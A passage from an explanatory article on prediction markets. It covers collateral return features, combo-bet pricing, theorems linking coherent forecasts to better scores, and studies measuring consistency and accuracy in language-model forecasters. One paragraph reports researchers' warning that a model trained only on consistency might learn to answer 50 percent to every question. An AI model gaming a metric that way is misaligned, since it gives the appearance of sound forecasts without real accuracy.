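Kalshi's Collateral Return feature reduces the cost of waiting by paying out early the money that a trader's combined positions are already certain to return. A trader with NO on A and NO on B would get $1 back early, since at least one of the shares has to pay. The rest of the position then pays another dollar only if C wins. Unlike on Polymarket, the trader doesn't receive a YES share on C, and may have trouble selling the original shares afterward.

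Gebele and colleagues say that Kalshi's feature also applies to some "directional" positions. If these include date ladders, a trader who paid 87 cents for YES on AGI by 2031 and NO on AGI by 2028 could collect the guaranteed dollar immediately instead of waiting up to 25 months. That would remove the main reason traders leave contradictory prices for different AGI dates uncorrected, at least within Kalshi.

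Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets traders convert in both directions, though turning YES shares into NO shares takes several steps and briefly requires some extra cash. By returning traders' money sooner, these exchanges make it worthwhile to correct smaller contradictions. The order books determine which price moves, so none of the exchanges has to decide which price is wrong.

### Combination bets

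Kalshi and Polymarket also let people bet on combinations of events, often called combos. According to Rana and colleagues, the exchanges usually either give a combo its own market or ask outside firms to quote a price for it. Each firm uses its own model, and nothing forces its quote to agree with the prices of the separate events, called the combo's legs.

Rana and colleagues requested prices on 33 Kalshi combos, each pairing a basketball game with a tennis match. Since the two results should be nearly independent, a fair price is about the product of the two separate prices. All 33 quotes were higher than that, and 13 exceeded the price of the cheaper leg, which is inconsistent with any probability distribution.

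These contradictions don't necessarily allow arbitrage. Combo prices on Kalshi are asking prices, so a trader who wants to profit from one that is too high has to find a buyer at that price. Among moderately active markets, the average gap between buying and selling prices was about 12 cents for combos and 5 cents for single events. Choosing the best quotes from all the firms narrowed the gap for combos by only about a fifth of a cent.

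Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied combos that people actually bought on Kalshi. The data cover 12,639 trades over 15 days in April and May 2026, with every leg from a different game. All the legs were between 30 minutes and four hours from closing, when prices on single games had been accurate. For each trade, Moshrefi divided the combo's price by the product of its legs:

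| Number of legs | Median price relative to the product |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.31 |

Combos with two to four legs typically cost no more than the product, while those with 11 legs cost 31 percent more. The figures for the longest combos come from fewer than 70 trades each. The result for two legs seems to contradict the 33 high quotes, but people may have turned down the worst offers, which would not appear in trade data.

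The combos also won less often than their prices implied. Those that cost 30 cents won about 24 percent of the time, and those that cost 40 cents won about 30 percent. The markup can't explain all of this shortfall, since the average combo cost only about 3 percent more than the product of its legs' prices. Many of the trades must have depended on the same games, so a few unexpected results could account for some of the difference. Moshrefi can't tell whether the markup is a fee, a charge for the risk of misjudging the combination, or the result of demand from people who like long odds.

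Neither study reports any combos on AI questions. If an exchange doesn't offer a contract on "AGI and catastrophe", traders generally can't build one from shares on the separate events, because no fixed mixture of those shares pays only when both happen. Someone has to create a question on the combination or quote a price for it.

Multiplying the separate prices would work much worse for linked AI questions than for unrelated games. With AGI at 60 percent and catastrophe at 6.4 percent, the product is 3.8 percent, but the chance of both in the earlier example was 6 percent. A firm that offered the combo at 3.8 cents would lose an average of 2.2 cents per share sold. If it kept multiplying, its price would stay too low no matter how many people bought the combo. To set a better price, it would have to estimate how much AGI raises the risk of catastrophe, without the thousands of past results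 available for sports.

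## Whether coherent prices are more accurate

With AGI at 60 percent and catastrophe at 6.4 percent, any price from 0 to 6.4 cents for "AGI and catastrophe" is coherent. The firm that sells it for 3.8 cents has therefore made no logical mistake, even though the true chance is 6 percent.

Coherent prices can therefore be badly wrong. Removing a contradiction might still move prices closer to the truth. A theorem guarantees one kind of improvement, but arbitrage doesn't always produce it.

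### The guarantee

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

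De Finetti used this score in 1974 to connect coherence with accuracy. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule, as long as the total is the sum of the scores on each question. They proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. No other set is sure to match or beat a coherent set, because every other set scores worse in at least one possible outcome.

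In the hypothetical date ladder, the forecasts were 59 percent for AGI by 2028 and 46 percent for AGI by 2031. Changing both to 52.5 percent has this effect on the Brier scores:

| When AGI arrives | 2028 question | 2031 question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 0.1681 → 0.2256 | 0.2916 → 0.2256 | 0.4597 → 0.4512 |
| In 2029, 2030 or 2031 | 0.3481 → 0.2756 | 0.2916 → 0.2256 | 0.6397 → 0.5012 |
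| Later or never | 0.3481 → 0.2756 | 0.2116 → 0.2756 | 0.5597 → 0.5512 |

The total score improves in every row, but the score on an individual question can get worse. If AGI arrives by 2028, the 2028 forecast was better before the change, and if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, the 2031 forecast was. The change therefore isn't guaranteed to improve the forecast for someone who cares about only one of the dates.

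The proof uses a graph of the two forecasts, where the coherent pairs fill the triangle described earlier and each corner is a possible outcome. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecasts to the corner for the actual outcome. Moving an incoherent pair to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners, so the total score improves whatever the outcome. The improvement is at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.0085 here. For a contradiction of 3 points, like the one between Kalshi's displayed prices for April and July 2028, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.00045.

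*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for many scoring rules that don't just add up the scores on each question. The rule must be proper, though. If the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, answers of 20 and 40 percent to the same question do as well as two answers of 30 percent, whatever the outcome.

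A similar geometric argument applies to training AI systems. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves that the coherent model nearest to a given language model is closer than the original to an ideal coherent model. As with the forecasts, the replacement can be closer overall but further away on a particular question.

### How arbitrage can spoil the better estimate

The theorem says that a better coherent set exists, but traders may not move prices to that set. Take the earlier pair of LMSR markets on AGI by 2031, with one at 20 percent and the other, which has a tenth of the liquidity, at 40. Arbitrage brings both prices to about 21.5 percent, even if the evidence favors 40. These are the total Brier scores before and after, along with the scores if both prices had moved to 30 percent:

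| | 20% and 40% | 30% for both | 21.5% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2031 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| AGI doesn't arrive by 2031 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Average if the true chance is 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average if the true chance is 20% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Arbitrage has made the prices coherent but the forecasts less accurate. If the true chance is 40 percent, the average total score rises from 0.52 to 0.55, and neither market shows the correct estimate any more. Moving both prices to 30 percent would have improved the total score whatever the outcome. But only common prices between about 29.3 and 31.6 percent guarantee an improvement, and arbitrage ends in this range only if the two markets have similar liquidity.

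The arbitrageur still makes a guaranteed profit of about $8.40 even though the forecasts are worse, because LMSR profits depend on the logarithmic score, with each market's improvement weighted by its liquidity. If the true chance is 40 percent, the deeper market's average logarithmic score improves by about 0.017 and the thinner market's gets worse by about 0.087. Multiplied by b, which is 1,000 in the deeper market and 100 in the thinner one, these become a gain of about $17.20 and a loss of about $8.75. Arbitrage therefore improves a total score that counts the deeper market ten times as much as the thinner one.

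Weighting forecasts by market depth makes sense if deeper markets are usually better informed, but there is no reason to do it if the depth comes from the fee a question's creator chose. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether removing contradictions makes forecasts more accurate in practice.

### Replays of two combinatorial markets

To isolate the effect of coherence, Kroer and colleagues put their sample of Predictalot's basketball bets through three market makers that differed only in how much they enforced it. The first ran separate LMSR markets, the second enforced a list of simple constraints, and the third also moved prices to the nearest fully coherent set when it had time.

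The data showed what bettors had paid but not the highest price they would have accepted. The researchers drew that maximum at random between the price paid and 100 percent, gave every order the same budget, and repeated the replay with five budgets and three sets of random draws. They measured accuracy by the logarithm of the probability that prices gave to what happened. Adding the full correction to the simple constraints produced these median improvements:

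| | Basic questions, such as a team's number of wins | Bets that people made |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Without the first 16 games | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| After the full correction first finished in time | 38% | 9% |

The figures in the last row overstate the improvement. The averages include resolved questions, which get a perfect score, so the average error shrinks as the tournament goes on and a small gain becomes a large percentage of it. Some of the gain also came from settling questions that game results had already decided.

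Even so, this is evidence that enforcing coherence improves accuracy, because the bets were the same in every version. Both versions with constraints were also much less sensitive to budget size than the separate markets. When a large bet pushed one price too far, bets on related questions helped pull it back. The replay was artificial in that no arbitrageurs corrected the separate markets, so the gain from automatic correction might be smaller in a market with active arbitrageurs.

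The results from WiseQ, the play-money market on the 2012 US elections, are more mixed. Dudík and colleagues replayed its trades with and without constraints between questions, and compared the two versions at the liquidity that turned out best for each:

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All the different bets that users made | Constraints better | No improvement |
| Presidential election | Constraints better | Separate markets slightly better |
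| Senate, House and governors | Constraints better | Constraints better |

Dudík and colleagues point out that their market maker is designed to do well on the logarithmic score. The starting presidential prices were also very accurate already, which left little room for improvement. Constraints helped most in the races where the starting prices were poor, and especially with bets on how many races each party would win. Those totals depend directly on the individual races, so pricing them in a separate market leaves out much of what traders have already revealed. The study supports the claim that coherence improves accuracy, but for most questions on only one of its two measures. All the questions also concern a single election, in which one national surprise could affect dozens of races.

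Another comparison in the same paper shows how little coherence guarantees. The comparison needed forecasts for all 1,275 pairs of states (counting Washington, D.C.) in the presidential race, such as the chance that Obama would win both Ohio and Virginia. PredictWise, a site that combined polls and market prices, forecast only single states, so the researchers filled in the pairs in two ways. One treated states as independent. The other ranked states by Obama's chances and assumed he would win a state only if he also won every state ranked above it. If he has a 55 percent chance in one state and a 40 percent chance in another, his chance of winning both is 22 percent under independence and 40 percent under the ranking.

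Both methods give coherent probabilities and assign the same probability to each individual state, but the ranking method was consistently more accurate. WiseQ was more accurate than either, although its program could leave some contradictions in place. Part of its advantage may have come from its designers' freedom to set a pair's starting price anywhere between the two extremes.

### Consistency and accuracy in language models

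Language models can answer thousands of linked questions, which makes it easier to compare consistency with accuracy. In December 2024, Paleka and colleagues ran their ten consistency tests on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured accuracy on 242 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold and on 1,000 questions generated from news articles.

In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean that forecasters' Brier scores got worse in exact proportion to the profit an arbitrageur could make from them:

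| Consistency test | Metaculus and Manifold questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| One event implies another | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Product rule for a conditional question | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten tests combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rule, which links the probabilities of AGI, doom given AGI, and both together, was the best guide to accuracy. The test that corresponds to a date ladder was a much weaker guide. A second measure of contradictions, which compares them with the random error of a forecaster that samples possible futures, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

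These results show that accurate forecasters tend to be coherent, but they don't establish that coherence caused the accuracy, because better models may do better at both. Errors on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the correlations for arbitrage profit.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it coherent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question and generates one or more linked questions, such as its opposite. It asks the underlying model all of them, adjusts the answers as an arbitrageur would, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the program reduced the kinds of contradictions it was correcting, especially when it repeated the process up to four times. It did not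 reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on the other tests.

This result is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers the total score on a question and its linked questions, while the experiment scored only the original question. Suppose a model gives an event 50 percent and its opposite 60. The adjustment lowers the event to 45 percent. If the model usually makes more mistakes on the oddly worded opposite, the adjustment brings error from the worse estimate into the better one.

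A forecaster can also pass several of the tests without knowing anything, by answering 50 percent to every question. Those answers are consistent for an event and its opposite, and for two wordings of the same question. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency alone might learn tricks like this.

Newer models still give contradictory answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as a return in either of the top two. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

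They measured incoherence as the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee per dollar staked. The average ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to almost 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 20 cents means that any coherent set of answers must differ from the model's by at least 20 percentage points on at least one question. Even GPT-OSS-120B's answers allowed a profit of at least 0.1 cents in 48 of the 100 cases.

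The models differed far less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, probably because the next day's stock return is hard to predict. The accuracy and coherence rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Like Paleka and colleagues' correlations, this shows that more accurate forecasters tend to be more coherent. Some of the models' training data might have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

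Adding an irrelevant note to the questions, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent, and the worst of these notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Asking all 14 questions at once almost eliminated the contradictions, which suggests that many of them come from answering each question in isolation, much as separate markets do. But a model can give 14 consistent estimates without learning anything new about the stock.

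Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. Researchers could measure contradictions in AGI forecasts the same way today, but they would have to wait until the questions resolved to check whether the more coherent models were also more accurate.

Some evidence suggests that training for accuracy produces coherence. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for correct forecasts. The model's answers to Paleka and colleagues' tests became less contradictory, although the training didn't target consistency. Andrews also stresses that a coherent model can have terrible beliefs. ArbitrageForecaster started from consistency and didn't become reliably more accurate, so the correlation between consistency and accuracy may mostly reflect what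 good forecasters know.

### A test that could identify the wrong price

None of these experiments followed individual price conflicts to see which price was wrong. A direct test would need many pairs of linked, resolved questions whose prices had contradicted each other. For each pair, researchers would record both prices when the contradiction appeared, the offers available in each market, how far each price moved before the contradiction disappeared, and the outcomes.

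Researchers should compare the prices' average scores, or check how often such events happen, rather than count which price was nearer the outcome. If two identical questions are priced at 20 and 40 percent and the true chance is 40 percent, the event fails to happen 60 percent of the time, so the wrong price of 20 percent is usually nearer the outcome. If such events happen in about 40 percent of cases, the higher prices were right.

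Testing whether coherent prices are more accurate takes a lot of data. If the two prices are 20 and 40 percent and the true chance is 40 percent, a study needs about 100 independent pairs before the expected difference in Brier scores is twice its standard error. If the prices are 20 and 25 percent and the true chance is 25 percent, it needs about 1,200. Contracts on the same election, or on the same company's next AI model, are not independent, so a study using them would need even more.

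The two questions in a date ladder can have different outcomes, so researchers can't directly compare how accurate their prices are. They could instead check whether each price scored better on its own question after the correction. If thin markets' scores usually improved when their prices moved toward those of deeper markets, traders would have a reason to adjust the thin market's price when the two conflict.

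A price recorded after a correction also reflects any news that arrived in the meantime, so it may be more accurate even if arbitrage didn't improve it. Researchers could limit this problem by studying contradictions that disappear within minutes. Choosing at random which leg to trade would be better. The experiment that pushed prices on 817 Manifold questions in random directions shows that this is feasible, at least with play money.

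The gap between Intrade and Betfair in 2012 was a small real-money version of the test. Rothschild and Pennock found that Betfair followed Intrade during the presidential primaries. The best simple forecast of Betfair's price 12 hours later was about 60 percent of Intrade's current price plus 40 percent of Betfair's own. But in the general election, Betfair gave the higher probability to Obama, who won. At one point on election night, the gap exceeded 23 points.

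In November, prices on the exchange that had led in the primaries were further from the outcome, while a single trader was spending millions to support Romney's price on that exchange. Betfair had also been more optimistic about Obama in 2008, until the difference disappeared in mid-October. But two elections are far too few to establish which exchange was more accurate.

The closest study uses puzzles with exact probabilities, so it doesn't need as many outcomes. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven AI models on the rule for combining conditional probabilities into a total, which also gives p(doom) from the chance of AGI and the chances of doom with and without it. In one type of puzzle, the model reads reports about a claim from sources with known track records. In separate sessions, it estimates the chance that the claim is true, the chance that one source is careful, the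 chance that the claim is true if that source is careful, and the chance that it is true if the source is careless. The last three estimates imply a chance that the claim is true, which Potash compared with the model's direct estimate and the correct answer.

Larger contradictions were associated with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly because when two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A contradiction is therefore a useful sign of error even when nobody knows the right answer.

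Potash also recorded which answer was closer to the truth when the two differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, or about 12 percentage points near 50 percent. Five models had enough such cases to compare. The errors are also in log-odds:

| Model | Cases | Average error of the direct answer | Average error of the calculated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
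| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

For Gemini, the calculated total was closer to the truth in 64 percent of the cases, while DeepSeek and Haiku had smaller average errors when they answered directly. Always using one kind of answer would therefore have improved accuracy for some models and reduced it for others. The samples are small, and puzzles that state their evidence are much easier to check than forecasts about AGI.

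Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM and Gemini contradicted themselves by the same amount on average, but GLM's contradictions mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's contradictions persisted across wordings, and its direct answers had a much larger average error, 0.73 compared with GLM's 0.41. A study of market prices could similarly check whether the gap between linked markets keeps changing direction or the same market is always priced higher.
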